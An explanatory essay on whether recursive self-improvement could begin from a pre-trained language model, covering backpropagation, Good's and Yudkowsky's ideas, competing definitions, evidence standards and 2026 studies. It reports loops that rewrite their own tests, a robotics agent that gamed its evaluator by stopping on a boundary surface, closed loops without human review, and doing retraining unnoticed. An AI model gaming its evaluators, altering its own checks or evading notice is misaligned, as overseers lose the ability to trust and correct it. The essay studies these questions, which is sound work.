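# Could recursive self-improvement start from a pre-trained language model and backpropagation?

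## How language models are trained, and the idea of a machine that improves itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system produces a better system, which then uses its greater ability to produce a better one still. Researchers define the term differently, but most definitions centre on this repetition. For decades the idea concerned machines that nobody knew how to build. It now concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models can write software and people use software to build them. Whether a language model could start the process depends a good deal on where its abilities come from.

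### Weights and next-token prediction

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers the network multiplies by are called its weights. A small model has a few billion weights, and Kimi K3, the largest openly downloadable model as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Before training, a model's weights are small random numbers, so its output is meaningless.

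Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. Given any stretch of text, the network estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The kettle is on the", a good model gives "stove" a high probability and "Tuesday" almost none. To write a whole answer, a program repeatedly picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

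Pre-training teaches the network to make this guess well. A training program feeds it passages from a very large body of text and compares its probabilities with the token that actually followed. The loss measures how wrong the guess was, and for language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true token. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. The body of text can be so large because it already contains the right answer at every position, so nobody has to label it. Learning to predict so much text can also produce a wide range of abilities, because those abilities improve the predictions. For example, being able to calculate helps the model predict the last line of a worked calculation.

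### One update by hand

Training then changes the weights to reduce the loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that give the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope. Backpropagation computes the slopes, and its best-known account is *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986). A forward pass computes the network's output, layer by layer. A backward pass then starts from the error at the output and uses the chain rule of calculus to work back through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error.

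A network with two weights can show this. The first weight turns the input x into a hidden value h = w1·x, and the second turns h into the output y = w2·h, so y = w2·w1·x. Let x = 1, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 0.8, and let the target be 1. The loss is the one Rumelhart and colleagues used, half the squared difference between output and target.

- Forward pass: h = 0.5 and y = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The loss is ½ × (0.4 − 1)² = 0.18.
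- Backward pass: the slope at the output is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The slope for w2 is −0.6 × h = −0.3. The slope for h is −0.6 × w2 = −0.48, and since x = 1 the slope for w1 is also −0.48.
- Update, with a step size of 0.1: w1 becomes 0.5 + 0.048 = 0.548, and w2 becomes 0.8 + 0.03 = 0.83.

The new output is 0.548 × 0.83, or about 0.455, and the loss has fallen from 0.18 to about 0.149. The calculation for w1 reused the −0.6 from the output. Because of this reuse, one backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, even in a large network. Estimating those slopes by nudging one weight at a time would take a separate run of the network for each weight.

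Training a language model repeats this step a great many times, using the next-token loss instead of the squared error and averaging the slopes over many passages at once. The optimizer is the rule that turns the slopes into a step. Rumelhart and colleagues had already refined the plain version by adding a fraction of the previous step to each new one, which makes the steps larger along a steady slope. Adam, a common optimizer today, also adjusts the step size for each weight separately. None of these methods is guaranteed to find the best possible weights. Gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, where every small step increases the loss even though other weights would give a lower one. Rumelhart and colleagues found, however, that their networks very rarely got stuck in a bad local minimum.

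Backpropagation and the optimizer make up the learning rule, the procedure that changes the weights during training. People designed this rule, and it stays the same throughout training.

### From text predictor to agent

A pre-trained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as in an exam, instead of answering it. Developers use post-training to make the model more useful. They usually begin by training it on examples of good answers, with the same next-token loss as in pre-training. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a program has to pass.

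Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and three are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.375. In a common version of the method, each correct attempt counts as 0.625 above average, and the update raises the probability of its tokens in proportion to that difference. Each wrong attempt counts as 0.375 below average, and the update lowers the probability of its tokens. Backpropagation computes the slopes, as in pre-training, but here the model learns from text it wrote itself, and only the problem and the score come from outside. If the score is a poor measure of what is wanted, training will improve the wrong thing.

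After post-training, developers normally freeze the weights and deploy the model. A user's instructions change the network's input but not its weights.

A frozen model can still act if a program around it turns its text into actions. The survey by Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, describes an agentic system as a language model plus a harness, meaning tools, context, memory, skills and executable code. The harness works in a loop that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It assembles the text for a call to the model, carries out the operation requested in the output, and adds the result to the text for the next call. To repair a faulty program, for example, the model may first output a request to run the program's tests. The harness runs them and adds the error message to the text. The model then proposes an edit, and the harness applies it and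 runs the tests again.

The harness matters to self-improvement in two ways. First, an agent with access to enough computers can run experiments, prepare data and start training another model, which a bare text predictor can't do. Second, the harness itself can improve. A system that saves a useful note or rewrites one of its tools may perform better later with the same weights. Zhou and colleagues classify self-improvement methods partly by whether they update a model's weights or the resources outside them.

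### What people design and what training finds

People design the architecture, which is the arrangement of operations inside the network. They also choose the training objective and the learning rule, and build the data pipeline that collects and cleans the text. All of this is ordinary code that a programmer can read and change, but the weights come from training rather than from a programmer.

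One experiment by Rumelhart and colleagues shows this division on a small scale. They trained a small network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, written as 104 facts of the form "person, relationship, person". Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, and the input held no information about nationality or age. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the facts, one hidden unit distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The network also correctly completed the four facts left out of training. The researchers had supplied the facts, the layers and the learning rule, but the network learned to represent nationality, generation and family branch during training.

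In that network they could look at six units and see what each had learned. Nobody can do this for billions of weights. In April 2025, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasted generative AI with a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed it to. Quoting his co-founder Chris Olah, he said that generative AI systems "are grown more than they are built". The comparison fits the weights, which developers don't set by hand, but it goes a little far if it suggests that developers do little, since they choose the data and the objective with great care.

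### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's seed

The idea of a machine that improves machines is older than any of these methods. Accounts of it usually start with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 article by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

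Good's argument starts from a machine that already beats everyone at everything, so it does not settle whether a weaker or more uneven machine could set off the same process. Even if a machine "could design better machines", each round of improvement may be smaller than the last. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a guess that has held up well. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess.

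Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was more concerned with how the process might begin. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gave the name "seed AI" to an AI designed to understand itself, modify itself and improve itself recursively. He had in mind a program whose designers build it out of many cooperating parts, and which comes to grasp what each part is for. At an advanced stage it could trace a line from its idea of what intelligence is, through its knowledge of its own thinking, down to its source code, and could then invent a new component and fit it in. (The Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only once it has proved that the change will help, belongs to the same tradition.)

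Yudkowsky also distinguished between weak and strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays roughly constant while the material it works on builds on itself. His example is human culture, where knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire and so grows faster and faster, while the brains that acquire it have barely changed. In strong self-improvement, the improvements also make the improver better. He thought that biology and human history contain only the weak kind, and that a seed AI would be the first instance of the strong kind.

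Yudkowsky did not think this was an easy way to create intelligence. A program too weak to understand its own design cannot do much to improve it, and he wrote that "we cannot rely on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core". In the early stages, human programmers would do nearly all the work, and the AI would adjust small parts of itself for which they had supplied a clear measure of success. Later summaries sometimes omit the requirement that the program understand its own design. The *Seed AI* encyclopedia entry on the discussion site LessWrong describes a program that would probably start with minimal intelligence and reach the human level by rewriting its source code over many rounds. Yudkowsky's version is more demanding and more plausible.

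A pre-trained language model seems to supply what Yudkowsky thought was missing, a core that is already fairly intelligent. It is a neural network, though, and he counted neural networks among the standalone tools that might help in the first stages of a project but could not stand in for intelligence. Unlike the seed he described, a language model has code that does not explain its abilities. An agent that read all the code that runs its own model would find instructions for multiplying large tables of numbers in a certain order, but nothing about how to write French or check a proof. Those abilities lie in the weights, which have no comments, named parts or record of why each value is what it is.

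Such a system can rewrite its harness much as Yudkowsky imagined, since the harness is ordinary code. It can also work on the designed parts of training, by writing a better data pipeline or training program and using it to make a successor. Its weights are harder to change. According to *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), in the usual methods of self-improvement the model chooses what goes into the optimizer and gradient descent writes the weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports one exception, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself, without gradients, and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had never seen. Smaller models of the same family either made no edit or tried changes that wrecked their performance.

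The seed, then, consists mostly of a pre-trained model, which each round might improve, and a learning rule, which people designed and which stays fixed. Can the two together produce a better model, which then produces a better one again, with little human help?

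## What counts as recursive self-improvement, and what would show it

Some people think recursive self-improvement is already happening and others think nobody is close, partly because they define it differently. All of them mean some feedback in which more capable AI systems help to make better ones, but they differ over how much is required. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill listed who uses which definition. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the site LessWrong count any feedback. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in their June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, use the term for an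 AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that "we are not there yet".

The term's meaning can vary even in discussions of one company. A month before that essay, a news column, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), applied the term to AI helping to speed up AI research, which Anthropic said it was already seeing. Clark has used both senses. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI labs become more productive at a compounding rate.

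Each of these uses has a drawback. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the broadest one could apply to almost any technology in history. Organisers of a workshop at ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, apply the term to agents that rewrite their own prompts and to pipelines that retrain a model on a schedule. Whether the growth definition is met also depends on how hard new ideas are to find. A fully automated laboratory could still slow down if each discovery took much more work than the one before, so Cunningham and colleagues treat automation and self-sustaining acceleration as separate conditions. The autonomy definition is about who does the work, so a model could meet it by training its successor without help, even if the successor were no better at training the next one.

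*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a more useful definition, based on how one improvement affects the next. A system produces a "recursive gain" when it helps make a successor that is better at the next step, either because the successor needs less work for an improvement of similar size or because it gets a larger improvement from the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires these gains to continue as each new system helps make another. People may still take part, and progress may speed up or slow down. This is close to Yudkowsky's strong self-improvement, in which the improver also gets better, but it adds something to measure.

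### Improving an answer, a system, an improver or a standard

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is whatever the round changes, Φ is the feedback it uses, I is the improver, the mechanism that makes the change, and k counts the rounds. If I stays the same in every round, the loop is ordinary repeated optimisation, however good X becomes. Recursion requires the improver to get better too. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar criterion, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces its next improvement.

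*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates four kinds of change, all of which an agent that writes programs might make. First, the agent may fix a bug in a draft, which improves only that answer. Second, it may save a note about the bug, rewrite one of its tools or train on the corrected program, and these changes persist in later tasks. Third, it may rewrite the procedure it uses to propose changes to itself, which alters the improver. Fourth, it may rewrite the tests that decide which changes are kept, which alters the standard of success.

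Allowing a system to edit its improver does not by itself make the improver better. In a language model, it is also hard to separate a lasting change from a change to the improver, because the model may use the same weights to answer users' questions and to propose the next change. Training such a model on mathematics could therefore make it a better or worse improver, even if nobody intended either.

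If a system rewrites its own tests, its score can rise because the tests got easier, and scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale. Liu and colleagues include evaluation in the improver's job, but these problems are easier to spot when the evaluator is separate.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes "bounded self-refinement" from open-ended self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement is improvement against a fixed, external evaluator. It tends to converge, and outsiders can check it. Open-ended self-improvement also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement, and has no fixed external standard. The distinction is helpful, but a loop that rewrites its improver while its results are still measured against a fixed set of tests falls between the two categories. Such a loop could be recursive and still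 easy to check.

The same survey grades loops by how much people are involved. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, people rely on an automatic signal, such as a test suite, to judge changes, but they audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system proposes, checks and applies its own changes with no human review. Chen, Wang and Qu place nearly all of the 1,250 papers under bounded self-refinement with a human on the loop. They sorted the papers largely by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts, so the classification is rough, and it covers work inside AI companies only to the extent that the companies publish it.

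### Whose self?

Suppose a model writes the code and chooses the data for training a second model. The second model may be much better than the first, but the first has not changed, so it is not obvious that anything has improved itself.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that what counts as the "self" depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In his view, the improvement is tied to a particular automatic signal that stands in for human judgment on a particular task. Something has to generate that signal and something has to change it, and he doubts that a model can supply equally good signals for every part of its own workings. He also points out that the AI agents in a group are usually copies with the same training. He expects that, without variety from elsewhere, their loop will amplify its own output, like a microphone held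 up to its own loudspeaker.

The usual reply is that recursive self-improvement doesn't require a single self. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as a process that can span a whole research system of AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers. Its defining feature is that improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. Good's argument already had this form, since his machine designs other machines. Experiments differ in what they improve. Of the 90 studies in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's collection that describe their own system as recursive self-improvement, 52 change part of the system that runs the loop, 25 change a component that the system uses afterwards, and 13 improve a separate target.

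This reply seems right about the word. A successor with new weights can continue the process as well as an edited original could, provided it goes on to do the improving. But the reply doesn't address Salvaggio's worry about the signals, and it makes the system's boundary matter more. In one robotics experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, people repaired the harness about twice for every change to the robot's skills that the loop accepted, so the system that improved included the engineers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore keeps "autonomous" recursive self-improvement as a separate, stronger term, and says that anyone who uses it should specify how much people did and where.

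### Five claims and the evidence for them

A rising benchmark score can support several different claims, some much better than others. Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish five. In the table, an independent score comes from tasks that did not influence the loop's choices and a grader that does not make the same errors as the loop's own evaluator.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The final system is better than the initial one | Independent scores for both, on equal budgets |
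| Accumulation | Performance rises from round to round | Independent scores for each round's system on one fixed set of tasks |
| Repeatability | The loop produces gains when it runs again | Two or more full runs from the same start, with independent scores and their spread |
| Improver gain | A later improver makes better successors than an earlier one | Both improvers applied to the same starting system on equal budgets, with independent scores for the successors |
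| Compounding | Improver gains themselves grow | The improver comparison repeated over a stated number of rounds, with the total cost |

Only the last two claims concern recursion in the strict sense. A loop whose improver never changes can satisfy the first three, as many useful systems do. The later claims also do not imply the earlier ones, since a later improver may be better than an earlier one even in a run whose scores did not improve.

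Independent scores matter because luck alone can produce a convincing curve. Suppose a loop scores its initial system and then 99 proposed changes that make no real difference, accepting a proposal whenever it beats the best score so far. The scores differ only by random error. The second system scored has a one in two chance of being the best yet, the third has one in three, and so on down to one in a hundred. These chances add up to an average of about 4.2 accepted "improvements". The best score is expected to rise by about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the error, so if that standard deviation is 2 points, the loop would show a gain of about 5 points without any real improvement. On fresh tasks with an unbiased grader, the expected gain is zero.

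Real loops don't meet these assumptions exactly, but the scores that guide them do diverge from independent scores. In ECG-RSI, a loop that trains a model to read heart traces, the error rate on the data that guided the loop fell from 39.63% to 21.33% over three rounds. The gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then to 0.38, and three of the benchmarks got worse in the last round. The divergence was starker in the robotics loop, which accepted a change only after several tests, including a held-out task, yet in 123 rounds the robot never completed the job it was meant to learn. The evaluator drew a spherical boundary around the target, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the surface.

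Researchers sometimes test one final system many times and report the spread of its scores. That spread measures the noise in the test. To learn whether the loop would find a comparable system again, they have to rerun the whole loop.

### The swap test

Suppose an agent scores 40 on held-out tasks, and its improver revises it three times, raising the score to 50, then 57, then 61. Each revision also changes the improver. These scores show accumulation, but measuring improver gain requires a separate experiment.

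They do not reveal what happened to the improver. The gains were 10, 7 and 4, which could mean that the improver got worse. It could equally have got better while the remaining problems got harder. If the gains had been 4, 7 and 10 the doubt would remain, because an unchanged improver might have reached systems that were easier to improve. The trouble is that each improver worked on only one system:

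| Starting system | First improver | Third improver |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | reaches 50 | unknown |
| 57 points | unknown | reaches 61 |

A swap test checks whether the improver itself has become better by giving a later improver the same starting system as the first. The experimenter gives the original 40-point system to the third improver, with the same budget the first improver had, and scores the successor on the held-out tasks. If the successor reaches 54, the third improver has added 14 points where the first added 10, an improver gain of 4. If it reaches 50, the third improver is no better than the first. If it reaches only 46, the third improver is worse, even though scores rose in every round of the original run. Any one result is noisy, so both improvers should have several attempts.

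The starting system has to be the same one, not just another system that scores 40, because systems with equal scores can have unequal room for improvement. More runs of the original kind won't help either. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if the system's state determines which improver acts on it, any number of such runs is equally consistent with the improver having no effect.

Showing compounding would take a series of these tests, with later improvers having increasingly large advantages over the first. For example, if the second improver brought the 40-point system to 51, the third to 54 and a fourth to 59, their advantages over the first would be 1, 4 and 9 points. The results should also include the resources used to produce each improver.

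Researchers often instead compare a run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays fixed, as they did for the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code. This comparison can show that letting the improver change helps over a whole run. But it does not show that a later improver beats an earlier one from the same starting point, because the improvers in the two runs are soon working on different systems.

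A few groups have run swap tests. In a test of the MetaRSI system, the original improver added 4.9 points to a copy of a released system, and the updated improver added 7.2 points to an identical copy on the same budget. The self-improved version of STOP, a program that improves programs, including itself, did better than the original with GPT-4, but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or with Mixtral.

The most instructive test may be one that ended in a tie. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a loop rewrote a research agent's harness for eight days. It accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Seven is not far above the 4.2 expected by chance in the simple model. Better evidence that the agent improved is that the final version also beat the original on four benchmarks outside the loop. However,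 the agent that proposed the rewrites was engineered by people and stayed fixed throughout the run.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They used the best agent discovered in the first 50 steps as the improver in three new runs, and the human-engineered agent as the improver in three others. All six runs started from the same system and lasted 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The discovered agent got near its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, which might mean it was faster. With three runs on each side, the researchers called the result inconclusive and judged that a decisive test would cost too much.

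These tests are simplest when the improver is a separate piece of code. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) explains why they are harder when the improver's knowledge is in a model's weights. If new knowledge is stored in a memory file, an experimenter can remove the file, leave everything else unchanged, and compare how the improver revises itself with and without it. Restoring old weights also removes the new knowledge, but it changes the model being revised as well. For a language model that trains successors, an experimenter could partly avoid this problem by giving the old and new models the same third model to improve, with the same data and computing budget.

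### What researchers have measured

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also counted how often studies supply the evidence their claims need. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, and found 173, 106 of them from since the start of September. Excluding surveys, position papers, pure theory and anything without a working loop left 114 studies, 90 of which apply the term to their own system.

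Most of the 90 test their product in some way. 90% of them evaluate it on more than the loop's own development tasks, but only 60% clearly use tasks that played no part in choosing the system. Only 22% give independent results for two or more full runs. Cost is probably one reason, since a single run may involve training models or thousands of agent attempts.

Twenty-six studies claim a better improver, and 23 of them report a relevant comparison. The comparison favours the new method in 22 cases. But only four studies ran an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point on matched budgets. Three of those found the later improver better, and the fourth, STOP, had a mixed result. Three more studies used the same starting point but did not state that the budgets matched. The others compared a changing improver with a fixed one, made some other comparison or made none.

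The four matched tests are too few to show how often loops improve their improvers. The lack of matched tests for the other loops is not evidence that they fail to do so. The search leaves out research on the same problem under other names, but older work does not look very different. Of the 20 well-known studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng used as a check, eight claim a better improver, and only STOP included the matched test.

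The counts also contain some error. A language model did the first reading of every paper, and a person then independently coded a random sample. A third reader sided with the person in 174 of the 177 cases where the two disagreed. In that sample, 45% of the studies that apply the term to themselves used tasks unconnected with selection, and 14% had independent results from repeated runs, so the figures of 60% and 22% may be too high. The count of four is more reliable, because an independent coder checked all the improver comparisons without seeing the earlier codes.

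## The argument that a language model could start the loop, and the abilities it assumes

Because so few experiments have compared earlier and later improvers, the case that a language model could start the loop still rests largely on argument. Bingham's doctoral dissertation, *Optimizing Neural Networks through Activation Function Discovery and Automatic Weight Initialization* (2023), made an early version of that argument. The dissertation used automatic search to find better activation functions, the formulas a network applies between its layers. On a standard set of photographs, eight of the nine discovered functions beat the usual default, and the best reached 77.8% accuracy, compared with the default's 76.6%. Bingham noted that such methods take only one step of improvement, partly because the search program is usually separate from the network it improves. Bingham suggested that a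 language model might go further if it had learned from the code and papers on GitHub, Stack Overflow and arXiv and was aware of its own code. It could then "conceivably" combine what the field knows and improve itself repeatedly.

### Six premises

The full argument needs six premises, and each assumes that the system has certain abilities.

| Premise | Abilities it needs | Section with the evidence |
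|---|---|---|
| 1. A pre-trained model has absorbed enough code and research to propose useful changes to AI systems | Coding, choosing problems | Language models doing AI research |
| 2. The existing learning rule can turn such changes into a better model | Running long experiments, diagnosing failure | Whether the learning rule has to change |
| 3. The loop can tell better from worse without people | Judging results | Judging improvements without people |
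| 4. The better model is also better at making improvements | Progress in the abilities above, and not only in test scores | Rewriting the program around a fixed model |
| 5. Gains feed back faster than further progress gets harder | Choosing problems well after the easy ones run out | Whether the gains would compound |
| 6. Compute (computing power) and data suffice | Making data and tasks, learning more from each experiment | Training a model on its own output; Whether the gains would compound |

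The proposals need not be brilliant. Some of Bingham's searches varied formulas at random and kept those that tested well. Random search takes a lot of compute when each test means training a large model, so it helps if the model proposing changes knows what others have tried. But it may not be able to go beyond what it has learned from them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a review of possible routes to superintelligence, describes an "abstraction barrier", where models that learn mainly from human concepts may be unable to form new ones. A loop that started from such a model would run out of ideas after working through the published techniques.

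Good proposals can still fail in training. If the learning rule can't turn them into better weights, improvement is limited to the harness. A run may also fail because of a bug, and an agent that can't diagnose the failure may throw away a good idea.

Poor judgement is harder to notice, because the loop keeps running and its score may keep rising. If models from one family propose the changes, set the target and mark the results, a higher score may show only that they agree with one another more. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) therefore requires some way to prove the current model wrong. An experiment could do this, so the premise does not require a person. Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers cites a related argument by Schaul that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if its feedback is informative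 and fits the target, its experience is broad enough and it has enough capacity.

If the better model is no better at making improvements, the loop becomes ordinary optimisation. For example, training might raise a model's mathematics score without making it any better at working out why a training run crashed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise argues that changing one component of a system need not improve the system's overall ability to do research.

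A recursive loop can also produce smaller gains each round. Suppose the first round adds 10 points, and each later round adds four-fifths as much as the one before. The total gain would never exceed 50 points. If each round instead added 10% more than the one before, the total would reach about 159 points after ten rounds and keep growing without limit. The fifth premise therefore affects how far the loop goes more than whether it can start.

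Shortages of compute or data can stop the loop even if the model has every ability it needs. Digital researchers may think quickly, but they still have to wait for large experiments to finish. More computers would help, but Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. A loop that needed a bigger data centre every year would therefore not qualify, however fast its models improved.

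### How capable the seed has to be

Unlike Good's argument, the six premises don't require a machine that already surpasses every human. According to *From AGI to ASI*, systems below human level may speed up AI research, and systems that only matched human researchers could speed it up further, because a company can run many fast copies of them. The paper also counts automated tuning of training settings and AI-assisted chip design among the weak loops that arguably exist already, in which people do the rest of the work.

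While engineers take part in the loop, they supply whatever the model lacks, so a model that can only write code is still useful. A closed loop, with no people in it, needs at least a minimum of every ability in the table. A model that wrote superb code but couldn't pick a worthwhile experiment would write good code for experiments that aren't worth running. Further rounds would help only if they added the missing ability, and it isn't obvious how they would if the loop can measure the quality of code but not how well the model chooses problems.

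Two accounts from 2026 roughly agree on what AI still lacks. A researcher named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. Early that year, Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that models were unreliable, though improving, at experiments lasting several days, and that they often failed altogether to come up with interesting hypotheses and research agendas.

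### Von Neumann's threshold

A seed that is too weak may get worse with every round. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) develops this idea from work that the mathematician John von Neumann began in the late 1940s. Machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, whereas living things can have more complex descendants. Von Neumann concluded that there is a "critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative". Above that size, machines could build others more complex than themselves, and the process could become explosive.

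His design for a self-copying machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a blueprint of all three. The copier first duplicates the blueprint. The constructor follows one copy to build a new machine from loose parts, and the controller attaches the other copy to it, so the offspring can repeat the process. The blueprint may also describe an extra part of the machine. A random change to the description of that part passes to the offspring, so useful changes can accumulate, as in evolution.

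Zhang and colleagues replace construction with simulation. Their self-improving program contains a full description of itself, runs that description for a limited number of steps, scores the result and rewrites the description. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that a program can obtain and use its own source code, so such programs can exist. The "introspection threshold" conjecture is that only a system that starts with this structure can keep improving itself without people.

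To apply the idea to language models, they look for four functions. The system has to model its own workings, use that model to predict its behaviour, compare the predictions with what it does, and change itself accordingly. They judge that current models have these functions only in part, and the evidence is mixed. In one experiment they review, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that researchers had trained to predict it. In another, researchers tested 21 models and found no sign that the models had special access to their own workings.

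The conjecture goes further than the theorem behind it, which covers only finite, self-contained programs that can deliberately change any part of themselves. The theorem shows that these programs need a complete description of themselves and something to interpret it, but it doesn't guarantee that the changes improve the program. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has a scale for measuring a language model's complexity, so the threshold has no numerical value.

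The analogy works well for inheritance, since a change affects later rounds only if the successor inherits it. A language model meets that condition easily because its weights and training code are files, which a computer can copy exactly. The analogy is much less convincing for self-knowledge. Von Neumann's copier duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, so even his machine doesn't have to understand itself. People have also made many generations of better language models without fully understanding how any of them works, by changing the data or the training code, running the learning rule and testing the result. A model could do the same with little insight into its own weights.

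Language models can degenerate, and the best-known way is model collapse, in which models trained generation after generation on their own output lose variety and accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues say that this would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself, so crossing their threshold would not prevent it.

A model probably needs some minimum level of ability to start the loop. Fan and colleagues' weight editing and the self-improved version of STOP both helped with a stronger model but not with weaker ones. However, these look like limits of the particular methods, and neither experiment shows that complete self-knowledge explains the difference.

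### Many small gains

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also proposes a threshold, but it belongs to the whole research process and doesn't correspond to any particular level of ability in the model. It depends on a ratio:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later AI research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and training, and σ is the rate at which progress gets harder. Small improvements grow over successive development cycles if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Suppose a is 3 and σ is 2. If 80% of the benefit survives, R is 1.2. If slow review or a shortage of computers cuts that to 60%, R is 0.9, even though the model is just as capable. People can take part in the research whether R is above or below 1. Burtsev offers scenarios rather than forecasts because existing tests don't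 measure how much an improvement in AI speeds up later AI development.

If many small automated gains are enough, the seed needs less ability than Zhang and colleagues require. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball describes AI research as mostly a laborious search for small improvements to data, code and training methods. He cites Amodei's estimate that human researchers at a single company find enough improvements to make its compute about four times as effective each year. Ball imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, 800 of them doing this kind of work and 200 looking for new paradigms. Agents that write code and run experiments could multiply the efforts of the 800 without having deep ideas, and could test the ideas of the 200 much faster.

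Even Ball is unsure how much this would achieve. Ten times as many researchers might bring ten times the yearly gain, though he thinks that unlikely. If people have already found most of the practical improvements, the extra researchers might only double the gain or raise it by a fifth.

This is a more plausible way to begin than crossing an introspection threshold, because the model can start with the abilities it already has. But it may never do more than speed up research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that AI's growing role in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of self-improvement. In Ball's account, people also still do some of the hardest work, including deciding which ideas get computing time. He expects these decisions to be much harder to automate than coding.

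### Early doubts about language models as seeds

In 2023, several people who had thought about recursive self-improvement doubted that it would start from a language model. That April, DragonGod's LessWrong post *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Relevant in the Deep Learning Paradigm?* argued that trained networks meet none of the criteria for Yudkowsky's seed AI, since nobody designs their inner workings. DragonGod expected AI to help develop better AI, but thought the cost of training each successor would limit the speed. One reader replied that self-improvement had always been about source code, and that the weights are more like compiled code, the form a program takes when it is ready to run. Another estimated that finding a good design might take several thousand training runs at $2 million or more each, which is at least $6 billion for 3,000 runs.

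*FOOM seems unlikely in the current LLM training paradigm*, a post from the same month about explosively fast takeoff ("FOOM" in slang), argues that even a model able to improve its own architecture would have to train the new version from scratch, which takes a long time and is hard to do unnoticed. This is still a good objection to an explosion within a day, but a much weaker one to a loop in which each round takes months.

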